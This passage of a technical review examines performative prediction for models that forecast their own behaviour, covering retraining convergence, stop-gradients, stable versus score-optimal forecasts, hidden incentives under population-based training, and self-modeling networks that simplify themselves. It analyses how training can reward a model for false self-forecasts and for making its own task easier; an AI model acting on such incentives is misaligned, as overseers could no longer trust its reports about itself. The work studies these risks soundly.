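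Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, recovered part of the result by looking at predictions instead of weights. The squared loss is convex in the prediction, whatever network produced it. They assume that the data depend only on the model's predictions, and they measure changes in the data with the χ² divergence, which is stricter than the earth mover's distance. Retraining then converges if

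√(Cε) · M/γ < 1,

where M is the largest gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction, γ is now the convexity in the prediction, and C limits how much the mix of cases can change. This version requires that the average of any two functions the network can compute is also one it can compute. Real networks don't satisfy that, but a large one can come close to the best prediction. For these, the factor must be below one half, and retraining reaches a neighbourhood of the stable predictions whose size depends on how well the network can approximate them.

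Mofakhami and colleagues tested this on a network with six hidden units that predicted loan defaults from real credit data. Simulated applicants changed some of their features when the model was likely to reject them. Retraining settled in the cases where the theory guaranteed it would. Khorsandi and colleagues later removed C from the condition by changing how it measures sensitivity, and proved that plain retraining can't have a better general guarantee under these assumptions.

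These conditions are sufficient for convergence but not necessary. In the running example, √ε · M/γ is about 2.3 on the χ² measure, above the limit of 1, yet retraining still converges. The χ² divergence also becomes infinite when one model produces an outcome that is impossible for another. This can happen at temperature 0 when a language model's answer changes, for example from "cat" to "bear".

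The assumption that data depend only on predictions is a more serious problem for self-prediction. After fine-tuning, two networks with identical forecasts can behave differently, and limiting how strongly the data respond to the forecast cannot rule this out. The assumption is reasonable when a model reads its forecast in its context, or when a bank's customers react to a score.

More general results, which cover non-convex losses, give weaker guarantees. In Li and Wai's work, as Kehrenberg and colleagues summarize it, training reaches a point where the gradient on the model's own data is small but perhaps not zero. Another round of training would then hardly change a self-forecasting model's weights, but its forecasts could still be false.

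### Strong influence and stable signals

The straight-line response in the running example is a simple case of the model in Hardt, where the expected outcome is

αf* + βh.

Here h is the deployed prediction, f* is what Hardt calls the "stable signal", and α is its strength. For a single question, αf* and β are the a and b of the last section, so this β is not the smoothness constant above. In one of Hardt's examples, the time people spend on a video depends partly on its quality and partly on the video site's own prediction, because the site displays videos more prominently when it expects people to watch them.

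Retraining with squared loss replaces the prediction h with αf* + βh. The fixed point is αf*/(1 − β), and retraining converges to it only if β lies between −1 and 1. Hardt restores convergence under stronger feedback by adding a penalty δh² to the loss, which pulls predictions towards zero. Such a penalty is called regularization, and its usual purpose is to help a model perform well on new data. Each round now gives

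(αf* + βh)/(1 + δ),

which converges whenever |β| < 1 + δ, to the fixed point αf*/(1 + δ − β). For positive feedback, any δ above β − 1 is enough.

The penalty makes the forecast settle, but on a false value. Suppose a model that forecasts its rate of giving way as p actually gives way at a rate of 0.1 + 1.5p, up to a maximum of 1. Plain retraining drives the forecast to 100%, which is accurate because the model then always gives way. With δ = 1, the forecast settles at 20%, but the model gives way 40% of the time. In general, the actual rate at the new fixed point is (1 + δ) times the forecast. So a developer would get a model that gives way less often than under plain retraining but underestimates how often it does.

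Hardt claims that the forecasts preserve the direction of the stable signal but not its size. If feedback is equally strong for all questions, the forecasts still rank them correctly by their stable part. Hardt also shows that rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round recovers this direction under positive feedback of any strength, from almost any starting point. But the ranking can be wrong when feedback varies between questions. With δ = 1, a question with a stable part of 0.10 and feedback of 1.5 ends at 0.20, while one with a stable part of 0.15 and feedback of 0.5 ends at 0.10. Anagnostides and colleagues warn more generally that extra regularization may remove the meaningful stable points.

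The same formulas hold for the logarithmic loss if the log-odds of the outcome, rather than its probability, are a straight-line function of the log-odds of the forecast. One example is the toy case where one weight scales the odds of both the forecast and the behaviour. The two log-odds then differ by a constant, so the feedback is exactly 1 and Hardt's formula has no fixed point. Repeated retraining raises the forecast from 30% to 70%, 93%, 98.6% and 99.7%. The forecast stays below the behaviour's actual probability each time, and the model ends up doing the same thing nearly every time.

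### Language models trained on their own text

Hardt applies the same idea to language models that learn from a mixture of real text and text from their previous version. Let P* be the distribution of the next token in real text, Pₜ the model's distribution after t rounds, and λ the share of generated text. With unlimited data, training reproduces the mixture exactly:

Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P* + λPₜ.

Each round therefore multiplies the difference between the model and real text by λ. With 10% real text, the difference falls to about a tenth after 22 rounds. It still approaches zero if the share of real text shrinks over time, as long as the shares of all rounds add up to infinity, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do. With no real text, the model does not change. Hardt's calculation leaves out sampling error, which matters in practice. The paper cites earlier studies in which models trained on generated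 text degenerated.

Developers often add new text to a pool instead of throwing the old text away, which makes convergence much slower. If 10% of each addition is real, the difference shrinks in proportion to t^(−0.1), so reducing it to a tenth takes ten billion times as many rounds. Pooling would slow self-prediction training too. In the running example, the distance from the true forecast would shrink roughly as t^(−0.3). Reducing it to a tenth would take about 2,000 times as many rounds, whereas it takes seven rounds in all when the developer uses only the latest record.

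In self-prediction training, the model produces every record, so there is no outside source comparable to real text. The stable signal would have to be the part of the model's behaviour that does not depend on the forecast. In the running example, this part accounts for only 10 of the 33 points at the true forecast, and the forecast itself causes the other 23. If there were no such part and behaviour simply matched the forecast, so that f(p) = p, every forecast would be true and retraining would never change it. The forecast would be accurate but would provide no information about the model beyond the forecast itself.

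### Measuring the feedback

Hardt's paper also shows how to estimate the feedback before retraining has converged. Subtracting one update from the next removes the stable signal, so that without regularization each change in the prediction is β times the previous change. Two successive updates are enough to find β, and with it the stable signal and the fixed point. With regularization, the ratio of the changes has to be multiplied by 1 + δ. If there are many questions with the same feedback, the formula pools them:

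β = (1 + δ) · ⟨fₜ₊₂ − fₜ₊₁, fₜ₊₁ − fₜ⟩ / ‖fₜ₊₁ − fₜ‖²,

where f is the list of predictions after each round and the angle brackets multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results, weighting each question by how common it is.

Hardt does not discuss models that forecast themselves, so using this method on them is an application of the theory, not an experimental finding. It would take two training rounds and three measurements. In the running example, the developer measures a rate of 73%, trains the model to forecast it, measures 61.1%, trains again, and measures 52.8%. The second drop is 0.7 times the first, so b = 0.7. The stable part is 0.611 − 0.7 × 0.73 = 0.1, and the true forecast is 0.1/0.3, or 1/3. Blandfort and Pawar's models went through only one of the two rounds this calculation needs. The model's original forecast can't easily stand in for the missing round, because the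 first round of fine-tuning also teaches the model the format of the task, which may also change its behaviour.

Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that when a single model makes all the predictions, each case appears with only one forecast, so the data can't show what would have happened under a different one. Collecting more records from the same version of the model would not solve this problem.

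The estimate is also very sensitive to noise. If the developer measures each rate with 1,000 runs of one question, the standard error is about 0.19 for b and 0.21 for the true forecast, which could then lie almost anywhere between 10% and 55%. Reducing both errors to about 0.02 would take 100,000 runs per measurement. Earlier errors also carry over, because a mistaken measurement becomes the next forecast and changes later behaviour. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derived confidence intervals that account for this and tested them partly on a language-model system in which a router decides which responses to sample and then learns from the results. Ordinary intervals, which account only for the sampling error of the latest round, contained the stable point much less often than they should have.

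Hardt's method also assumes that the stable part doesn't change between rounds, but fine-tuning may change it. If the stable part rose from 0.10 to 0.12 in the second round, the developer would calculate a feedback of 0.53 instead of 0.7, and would conclude that a forecast of 48% would come true when the correct figure was 40%.

Training two copies of the model from the same weights could avoid this problem. The developer would train one copy to forecast 10% and the other to forecast 90%, with equal amounts of data, and compare their behaviour. Any change that fine-tuning causes regardless of the forecast would affect both copies and cancel out. In the running example, the copies would give way 17% and 73% of the time, so the slope is again 0.7. Because the forecasts are so far apart, 1,000 runs of each copy would reduce the slope's standard error to about 0.02.

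But two points can't show whether the response is a straight line. On the S-shaped curve, the two copies would give way 12% and 88% of the time. The developer would calculate a slope of 0.94 and conclude that the only true forecast is 50%, which is the one fixed point that retraining moves away from.

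## Accurate or merely predictable: what the training optimizes

Retraining fits each new forecast to behaviour the developer has already measured, so it doesn't reward the model for becoming easier to predict. Other training methods use the same questions and the same loss, and can differ from retraining by only one line of code, but they do reward this because they count the forecast's effect on behaviour as part of its score.

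### Two slopes of the same loss

The expected squared loss of a forecast p about behaviour q is again q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Raising p slightly changes this loss directly, at the rate 2(p − q). Because q = f(p), it also changes the behaviour, and this changes the loss at the rate f′(p)(1 − 2p), where f′(p) is the slope of the response function. The full slope is the sum of the direct and the indirect term:

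2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

A developer can leave out the indirect term with a stop-gradient, an instruction that returns a number unchanged but makes the program treat it as a constant when computing slopes. Treutlein and Hudson point out in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that no ordinary mathematical function does this, since a function that returns its input has a slope of 1. With a stop-gradient on the behaviour, only 2(p − f(p)) remains, and gradient descent stops only where the forecast is true.

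Without the stop-gradient, descent also follows the indirect term. If behaviour tends to follow the forecast (f′ is positive), this term lowers forecasts below one half and raises those above it, and the behaviour shifts in the same direction. At an accurate forecast the direct term is zero, but descent still changes the forecast unless the indirect term is also zero. The indirect term is zero only if the forecast is exactly one half or if f′ is zero at that forecast, meaning that a small change in the forecast would not affect behaviour.

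Descent searches for performatively stable forecasts with the stop-gradient and performatively optimal ones without it. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. If the behaviour f(p) that results from a forecast p is held constant, the only best forecast of that behaviour is f(p) itself, so refitting leaves p unchanged exactly when p = f(p).

This works only if the scoring rule is strictly proper. Suppose a developer scored the running example, f(p) = 0.1 + 0.7p, by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. A forecast of 0 leads to a rate of 10%, and the best-scoring forecast for a 10% rate is 0. A forecast of 1 leads to a rate of 80%, for which the best-scoring forecast is 1. Both forecasts would be stable but false, and the true forecast of 1/3 would be unstable.

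### The best score in the running example

With the squared loss, the performative risk of the running example is

PR(p) = 0.10 + 0.50p − 0.40p².

| Forecast | Actual rate of giving way | Inaccuracy (p − q)² | Unpredictability q(1 − q) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 62.5% | 53.8% | 0.008 | 0.249 | 0.256 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

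A forecast of 0 has the lowest loss, even though it misstates the model's behaviour by ten percentage points. That error adds 0.01 to the loss, but the behaviour is so much more regular than at the true forecast that unpredictability falls by 0.13.

As a function of the forecast, the loss is an upside-down parabola that peaks at 62.5%. Descent lowers the forecast to 0% if it starts below the peak and raises it to 100% if it starts above, and at 100% the model gives way 80% of the time. In the last section, retraining brought a model's forecast down from 90% to 1/3. Descent on the full loss would instead raise that forecast to 100%, which would reduce the loss from 0.226 to 0.200 but make the model give way more often.

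The logarithmic loss is infinite if an event occurs after a forecast of 0, so it makes the best forecast less extreme, but still not accurate. The best forecast becomes about 4%, and the model then gives way about 13% of the time.

For any linear response a + bp, the squared loss is a + (b − 2a)p + (1 − 2b)p². Retraining converges whenever b is between −1 and 1, but the loss is convex only if b is at most 1/2. When b is between 1/2 and 1, retraining therefore converges to the accurate forecast, but the loss is always lowest at a forecast of 0 or 1.

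With weaker feedback, the best-scoring forecast can lie between 0 and 1 and still be inaccurate. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If a forecast of p makes heads come up at a rate of 0.45 + 0.3p, the accurate forecast is 64%, but the best-scoring one is 75%, after which heads come up 67.5% of the time. Exaggerating improves the score because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

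### When the accurate forecast scores worst

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that the stable point can have the highest loss of any model. In their example, the model is a number θ, the data point z it produces is always εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². The performative risk is therefore (γ/2 − εβ)θ². Retraining converges to θ = 0, the only stable point, if ε is below γ/β. But if ε is above γ/(2β), the risk is negative everywhere except at θ = 0, where it is zero. Between these two thresholds, retraining therefore converges to the worst model, and the gap to the best one grows without limit as the permitted range of θ widens.

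A small change to the running example has the same effect, although their loss is not a scoring rule for forecasts. If the part of the rate that doesn't depend on the forecast is 0.15 instead of 0.10, the true forecast is 50%, with a loss of 0.25. Every other forecast has a lower loss, and the lowest is 0.15, at 0% and 100%.

Miller and colleagues also prove a general threshold for convexity. It requires mixture dominance, which means that any fixed model's loss on the data from deploying a blend of two sets of weights is no higher than its loss on the corresponding mixture of the two sets of data. The performative risk is then at least as sharply curved as a parabola with second derivative γ − 2εβ. Mixture dominance holds for any loss when outcomes are yes-or-no and the response is a straight line. For the squared loss and positive feedback b, the formula gives 2 − 4b, which equals the curvature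 in the running example.

Strong influence doesn't always produce this problem. In another of their examples, a forecast of an election margin shifts the margin but not the random spread around it, and the performative risk is convex however strong the influence is. The spread is fixed, so a forecaster can reduce the inaccuracy but not the unpredictability. With a yes-or-no outcome, the rate q determines the unpredictability q(1 − q), so a forecast that moves the rate generally changes the unpredictability too. A model that forecasts the length of its answers might therefore gain less from regularity than one that forecasts whether it will give way, if the forecast doesn't affect how much the lengths vary.

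Most of this literature treats the optimum as the real goal. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, and Kehrenberg and colleagues describe stability mainly as a proxy for optimality that is easier to certify and requires only retraining. That ranking makes sense for an institution that wants low losses however it gets them. But someone who asks a model what it will do wants a true answer, so the stable point is the better target. Oesterheld and colleagues accordingly use fixed points as their standard of honesty.

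### How far the best-scoring forecast is from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues studied a forecaster, human or AI, that knows how its forecasts affect events and maximizes its expected score. They proved that its forecast will normally be false. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any fixed point with no probability at 0 or 1, there is a response that has only that fixed point but under which another forecast scores better. This holds even when the feedback is weak enough for retraining to converge. If the response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, an optimal forecast away from 0 and 1 has zero probability of being true. This is because a true forecast can be optimal only if the indirect term in the full slope happens to be zero at that forecast.

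Setting the full slope to zero also gives the size of the error. For a yes-or-no question under squared loss, the best-scoring forecast between 0 and 1 satisfies

|p − f(p)| = |f′(p)| · |p − ½|.

The error is therefore at most L/2, where L is the steepest slope of the response, even when the optimum is at 0 or 1. If L is below 1, the distance from the optimum to the fixed point is at most L/(1 − L) times |p − ½|. Oesterheld and colleagues prove versions of both bounds for any number of outcomes.

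In the running example, the error is 10 points, against a limit of 35. The distance to the fixed point is 33 points, but its limit is more than 100 and so rules nothing out. Other responses reach the limit on the error. For example, if the model gives way at a rate of 0.2 + 0.4p, the true forecast is again 1/3, but the best-scoring forecast is 0. The model then gives way 20% of the time, an error of 20 points. In simulations with straight-line responses, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the worst cases reach both limits for slopes up to 0.5. At higher slopes the worst error shrinks, because behaviour follows the forecast so closely that almost any forecast is nearly true.

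They also generated 1,000 random linear responses with five possible outcomes and solved 948 of them. The best-scoring forecast differed from the actual probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers, and from the fixed point by 0.15. These are toy responses, and a language model's feedback could be much weaker. Perdomo and colleagues proved a bound on the distance between stable and optimal points. For a yes-or-no question under squared loss, this bound equals the strength of the feedback. With feedback of 0.05, the two points are at most five percentage points apart, so the choice of objective makes little difference.

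The choice matters more when there are several fixed points. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting chance of a run. As on the S-shaped curve, retraining settles on 10% or 90%, depending on where it started. Maximizing the score removes this dependence, but the result is worse for the bank. The lowest squared loss on their curve, 0.054, comes from forecasting a run with certainty, after which a run happens 94.6% of the time. Forecasting 10% gives a loss of 0.09.

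### Which training methods do which

In supervised training on sampled outcomes, each recorded answer is treated as a fixed label, so the program computes no gradient through it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the average update then equals the stop-gradient update, even if each outcome depends on the forecast just made. Using batches of outcomes or averaging over past records creates the same incentive. Binder and colleagues, and Blandfort and Pawar, fine-tuned their models this way. The repeated correction that Perdomo studied is also of this kind, and it leads to stable forecasts rather than optimal ones.

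A developer could lose the stop-gradient while trying to save computation. For a yes-or-no question, the network already computes the probability of each answer, so a program can use that probability as the target instead of sampling many answers. But the target then depends on the same weights as the forecast, so training will adjust the behaviour as well unless the code includes a stop-gradient. If the loss is (p − q)², the behaviour may move to meet the forecast. The expected squared loss and the logarithmic loss also fall as the behaviour becomes more predictable, and they reach zero when forecast and behaviour are both 0 or both 1.

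Policy gradients, a common method in reinforcement learning, optimize the full loss. The model samples a forecast, receives its score as a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat forecasts that scored above average. This reward includes the effect of the forecast on the behaviour. In the running example, a model that tried forecasts of 33% and 0% would get average losses of 0.222 and 0.10, and would learn to forecast 0%. A learned value function leads to the same result. It estimates the average score of each possible forecast from random trials, and the model picks the forecast with the highest estimate.

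Research on policies that change their own environment has found a similar division. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites one method that converges to a stable policy and a set of policy-gradient-style algorithms that converge to an optimal one. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, lists ordinary stochastic gradient descent among the methods for stability and performative gradient descent among the methods for optimality. Performative gradient descent estimates the full slope, including the model's effect on the data.

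Reinforcement learning can keep the stop-gradient if the program draws two forecasts independently, lets one influence the behaviour and scores the other. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a method of this kind, called decoupled approval, for scores with no usable gradient.

A "no-regret" guarantee can also refer to different objectives. The methods of the last section are compared with the best alternative in hindsight, and that alternative can be scored on either of two sets of outcomes. If it is scored on the outcomes that actually occurred, a model that always forecasts 1/3 in the running example has no regret. If it is scored on the outcomes it would have caused, the same model has a regret of 0.122 per round relative to always forecasting 0. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that low regret of the first kind is equivalent to a low average prediction error.

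These results describe which forecasts the updates favour during training. Treutlein and Hudson caution that a model may still optimize something else on new questions. They also consider a stop-gradient only a partial safeguard, since a system that searches for a true forecast may settle on one with bad consequences. They think the safest forecasters would predict only what they can't influence.

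### Selecting models by how well they predict

Choosing among models can undo the effect of a stop-gradient, even when all of them trained with it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrates this with a very small prediction task. At each step, the learner forecasts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best forecast for each is 0. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will not vary at the next step. Such a forecast is less accurate on average at the current step but makes the next step easier to predict.

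Learners that used ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the learners often made the false forecast, and shorter intervals between replacements made this more common. The gradient updates still had no term for the effect on later steps, but the selection step created an incentive by copying learners that had happened to make their own task easier.

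A second task shows that a learned value function can be wrong even if it is set to count only the immediate reward. The learner plays a game against its own previous move, in which cooperating loses half a point now and adds one point in the next round. A learner that maximizes only the current reward should never cooperate. But in three of five runs with Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, the learner cooperated about 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so most rounds in which it cooperated came after another cooperative round, and the estimated value of cooperating included the point earned by the previous move. The same mistake could affect a model whose behaviour responds to its earlier forecasts, if training attributes the resulting score to the latest forecast.

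Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site, where showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic and attracted readers who already liked it. Population-based training made the site's predictions accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. It increased these changes only in systems that were more than 60% accurate, and reduced them in less accurate ones. The researchers had built the possibility of such changes into the simulation, so the experiment shows that selection amplified them, not that they would occur on a real site.

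As a remedy, they rotated the learners among several copies of the environment, so that each learner inherited conditions that another had created. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two small tasks, except in some cases with small populations and short intervals, but it didn't work well on the simulated news site. It also has no obvious counterpart for a model that changes its own behaviour through its weights, because moving the model to another environment would move the changed behaviour with it.

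Developers of language models also select when they save several versions during training and keep the one that tests best. Suppose a developer re-measures each version's behaviour and keeps the version with the lowest loss. As the table in the first section shows, a version with a wrong forecast and more regular behaviour can have a lower loss than one with a perfect forecast of its unchanged behaviour, in which case the developer would keep the inaccurate version. Re-measurement is necessary to detect drift, but selecting on the total loss after re-measurement rewards regular behaviour.

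Comparing versions only on the squared gap (p − q)² would mostly avoid this. Estimating q from n runs adds noise, which inflates the measured squared gap by q(1 − q)/n on average. Unless the developer subtracts this term, the comparison still slightly favours regular behaviour.

### Regularity without a search for it

Behaviour can also become more regular even when training doesn't reward regularity. If someone often asks a forecasting system what they will do next, and tends to do what it says, even an ordinary forecast makes them a little more predictable. The system learns the new pattern and forecasts it with more confidence, which makes the person more regular still. Although the system is trained only to be accurate, the result may be the same as if it had searched for predictable behaviour. If it had learned how the person reacts to forecasts, it could even forecast the end point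 of this process immediately.

The convergence results show that this depends on how the person follows the forecast. Suppose they have a habit of doing something 1/3 of the time. They choose at random with the forecast's probabilities in 70% of cases and follow their habit in the rest. If the forecast probability is p, their rate is 0.7p + 0.3 × 1/3, as in the running example. Retraining converges to 1/3, the rate they would have had without any forecasts, so they end up no more regular than before. If the first forecast was 0, they become less regular during retraining, as their rate rises from 10% to 33%.

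Suppose that in 70% of cases the person does whatever the forecast calls more likely, and that otherwise they follow a habit with a rate of 60%. A forecast of 60% then produces a rate of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 88%. Retraining raises the forecast to 88%, which is accurate and remains so. Unpredictability has fallen from 0.24 to 0.11, although every update was made only to improve accuracy. The argument therefore works when behaviour is further from 50% than the forecast that caused it. The same happens near the middle fixed point of the S-shaped curve.

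Farina and Perdomo conclude from their theorem that common methods such as gradient descent prevent runaway feedback loops, by which they mean a developer having to keep retraining because each model is out of date as soon as it is deployed. The theorem doesn't limit how regular the behaviour becomes. The person with a rate of 88% and the contrarian model with its mixture of forecasts near one half are both in stable states. For the contrarian model, the stable mixture is also optimal, because any more confident forecast would be badly wrong.

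When a model forecasts itself, training can also change its behaviour through the shared weights, and a stop-gradient doesn't prevent this. Let ∇p and ∇q be the lists of slopes of the forecast and the behaviour with respect to each weight. One small step of descent with the stop-gradient changes the behaviour by about

−2η(p − q) ∇p·∇q,

where η is the learning rate and the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The direction of this change depends on whether the forecast was too high or too low, and on whether the weights tend to move forecast and behaviour the same way. It may make the behaviour more regular or less. If the forecast is too low and the two move together, for example, a behaviour with a rate of 70% becomes more regular and one with a rate of 30% becomes less so.

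Without the stop-gradient, there is a further change of about

−η(1 − 2p) ‖∇q‖².

This always moves the behaviour towards the answer with the higher forecast probability. A stop-gradient removes this push but leaves the side effect, which can be just as large. In the toy case with a single shared weight, the side effect alone made the behaviour almost certain.

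## Networks that predict their own internal states become simpler

If training can adjust both the forecast and the behaviour, and the model has nothing else to do, it can reach a perfect score by making the model always do the same thing. A model usually has a task as well, which limits how far its behaviour can move. Suppose a model does its task best when it gives a certain answer 40% of the time, and suppose its forecast always keeps up with its behaviour, so that p = q. The inaccuracy (p − q)² is then zero and only the unpredictability remains, so training minimizes

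q(1 − q) + λ(q − 0.4)²,

where λ is the weight of the task relative to self-prediction. For λ above 1.25, the minimum is at

q = (0.4λ − 0.5)/(λ − 1).

The best rate is 0.39 at λ = 10, close to what the task requires. It falls to 0.35 at λ = 3, 0.20 at λ = 1.5, and 0 at λ = 1.25 or below. At a rate of 0, the model ignores the task, never gives the answer, and forecasts with certainty that it won't.

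The pull towards 0 comes from scoring the forecast against sampled acts. Even a perfect forecast of 40% then has an expected loss of 0.24, which only a change in behaviour can reduce. The pull disappears if the program scores the forecast against the rate q itself, because p = q = 0.4 then gives a total loss of zero for any λ.

A network's internal states are like the rate q in this respect. For a given image, each unit outputs a definite number, its activation, rather than a random draw. A network could therefore learn to predict its activations perfectly without changing them, but in experiments, networks changed anyway.

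### Predicting a hidden layer

The finding comes from Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*. They took the idea from a theory in neuroscience that the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, and they expected that a network trained to predict itself would make itself easier to predict. They trained small networks to classify images or text. The last layer of each network also had extra outputs, â, that predicted the activations a of one or more earlier layers. The loss was

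w_c L_c + (w_s/n)(â − a)²,

where L_c is the classification loss, n is the number of activations predicted, and w_c and w_s set the importance of the two tasks. The researchers used no stop-gradient, so training could improve the score by changing either â or a.

| Task | Network | Self-prediction weight | Spread of final-layer weights | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | One hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units | 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 | Narrower, mostly more so at higher weights | Almost unchanged in most versions |
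| CIFAR-10 (small colour images) | ResNet-18 with an added hidden layer of 2,000 units | 0.5, 1 or 2 | Narrower, with no steady trend | Not improved |
| IMDB (film reviews) | Word embeddings and a hidden layer of 128 units | 100 or 500 | Narrower, more so at 500 | Slightly better |

They trained each version ten times and compared it with a network that had only the classification task. Before measuring complexity, they removed the self-prediction outputs so that all the networks had the same structure. Their first measure was the standard deviation of the weights in the last layer. When many weights are near zero, the layer makes little use of some of its inputs, which makes the network effectively simpler.

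The second measure was the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which can be read as half the number of weights that a trained network effectively uses. As ε gets smaller, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as a power of ε, and the RLCT is that power. With two weights u and v and a loss of u² + v², these settings form a disc of area πε, so the RLCT is 1. If the loss is u² and v makes no difference, they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so the RLCT is 1/2. On this measure, self-prediction simplified the networks on all three tasks, and giving self-prediction more weight in training simplified them further.

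The exceptions were the MNIST networks with 64 or 128 hidden units, which failed to learn the digits properly at self-prediction weights of 20 and 50. Their RLCT values at those weights were meaningless because training had not found a minimum. This resembles the worked example at low λ, where ignoring the task gives the best score. The division by n may have contributed, because it makes each activation count eight times as much in a network of 64 units as in one of 512.

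The RLCT results are uncertain. Nobody can calculate the RLCT of a realistic network exactly, so Premakumar and colleagues estimated it by moving the weights randomly around their trained values and recording how much the classification loss rose. They chose the settings by looking at the loss curves, and they report that a standard check on the sampling gave poor results. The estimates may also be biased in favour of their hypothesis, because the networks were trained on the joint loss and their weights need not be at a minimum of the classification loss alone. If some random moves lower that loss, the average rise is smaller and the network seems simpler than it is. A heavier self-prediction task would tend to leave the weights further from that minimum and so increase the error.

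### Self-knowledge or smaller activations

Part of the team described the work in a forum post, *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*. A commenter suggested a more mundane explanation. The network could score well on self-prediction without any self-knowledge by always guessing that the activations are zero, while training made them very small. The extra loss would then just be an indirect form of activation regularization, a penalty of ‖a‖² on the size of the activations.

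The team answered that the forecast is a linear function of the activations, â = Wa + b, so the loss is

‖(W − I)a + b‖²,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. This is a penalty on activations whose strength depends on how far W is from the identity. They argued that the dynamics are more complicated than simple shrinkage, since W and a change together, but they agreed that a comparison with plain activation regularization was a good idea and promised to run it. The 2024 paper doesn't include one.

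A case with a single unit shows how far shrinkage could go. Let the activation be sx, where x is an input with a mean square of 1 and s is a weight that sets the activation's scale. Let the forecast be w times the activation. The average self-prediction loss is

(1 − w)²s².

If w starts at 0, this is s², the activation penalty. Gradient descent lowers the loss both by raising w towards 1 and by shrinking s. With small steps and equal learning rates, (1 − w)² and s² fall by equal amounts, so their difference stays constant.

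The result depends on the starting scale. If s starts at 2, w reaches 1 and s ends at √3, so the forecast is perfect and the activation has shrunk by 13%. If s starts at 0.5, s shrinks to zero and w reaches only 0.13. The loss is zero in both cases, but in the second the network has learned almost nothing about the unit, which no longer responds to its input. Training on a classification task that needed the unit would counteract this shrinkage, so the units most likely to shrink to zero are those that matter little to the task.

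The single-unit case may also explain why W did not reach the identity in the team's experiments. Setting W to the identity would make the self-prediction loss zero without hurting classification, because the class scores use separate weights. Another commenter asked why training didn't find this solution. *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer* reports that W moved towards the identity but stayed measurably different from it, which the team attributed to local optima. But for fixed activations, the loss is convex in W and has no inferior local optima. Shrinkage would be enough to explain the gap. The gradient on W is 2(W − I)aaᵀ, so once the activations hardly vary in some direction, W stops changing in that direction, even if it hasn't reached the identity.

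The narrower spread of the final weights fits this account less directly, because a network with smaller activations needs larger final weights to produce equally confident class scores, which might widen the spread. However, smaller activations also produce smaller gradients on the final weights, which would have slowed the growth of those weights in the MNIST and IMDB experiments, where training used ordinary gradient descent. The CIFAR-10 network used Adam, which rescales each step by the size of recent gradients and so largely removes this effect. Its spread was still below that of the comparison network but did not narrow steadily as the self-prediction weight rose.

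Premakumar and colleagues report the networks' accuracy on digits, images and reviews, but not the accuracy of their self-predictions, as another commenter pointed out. The raw error alone would not show how well the networks predict themselves, because halving all activations cuts the squared error of guessing their average to a quarter, even though the guess is no more informative. Dividing the error by the variance of the activations would be a fairer measure. Researchers could also train a control network to predict the activations produced by a different, randomly chosen image. That network could learn only typical values, so if it became just as simple, self-knowledge would not be the cause.

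Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, used a similar control on a related problem. A system of 24 components disabled or replaced some of its own parts, recorded the effects, and learned to predict the effects of changes it had not tried. Its error on untried changes fell from 0.0335 with 4 recorded changes to pairs of components to 0.0148 with 56. In another test, the error was 0.0138 with the correct records and 0.0740 when Tomaszewski shuffled which effect belonged to which change, so the predictions depended on real information about the system. Tomaszewski cites Premakumar and colleagues' finding but did not try to replicate it or test whether learning to predict itself made the system simpler.

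If self-prediction makes a network more regular, other networks should be able to predict it more easily. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tested this in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained image classifiers, some of which also learned to predict their own attention scores, the numbers that set how much each part of an image influences the rest of the calculation. Self-prediction had only 5% of the total weight in the training objective. A second network was better at telling real records of the first network's attention from scrambled ones when the first network had learned to predict its attention. They found that added complexity alone did not explain the benefits. However, the self-predicting networks also had layers that edited their attention, and the records included those edits, which could have made the patterns easier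 to recognize. This task was also much easier than predicting what a network will attend to.

### Representations that predict themselves

Researchers in representation learning call the extreme form of this problem collapse. They train a network to turn each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, that is useful for later tasks. In self-predictive methods, the network takes one version of an image, such as a crop, and predicts its own representation of another version. If it gives every image the same representation, its predictions are always right, but the representations contain no information about the images. Similarly, a model can forecast its own behaviour perfectly by always doing the same thing.

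Two such methods, BYOL and SimSiam, nevertheless learn good representations. Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, explained why with a linear network. The network represents an input x as Wx, and a separate predictor W_p tries to turn the representation of one version, x₁, into that of the other, x₂. The loss is

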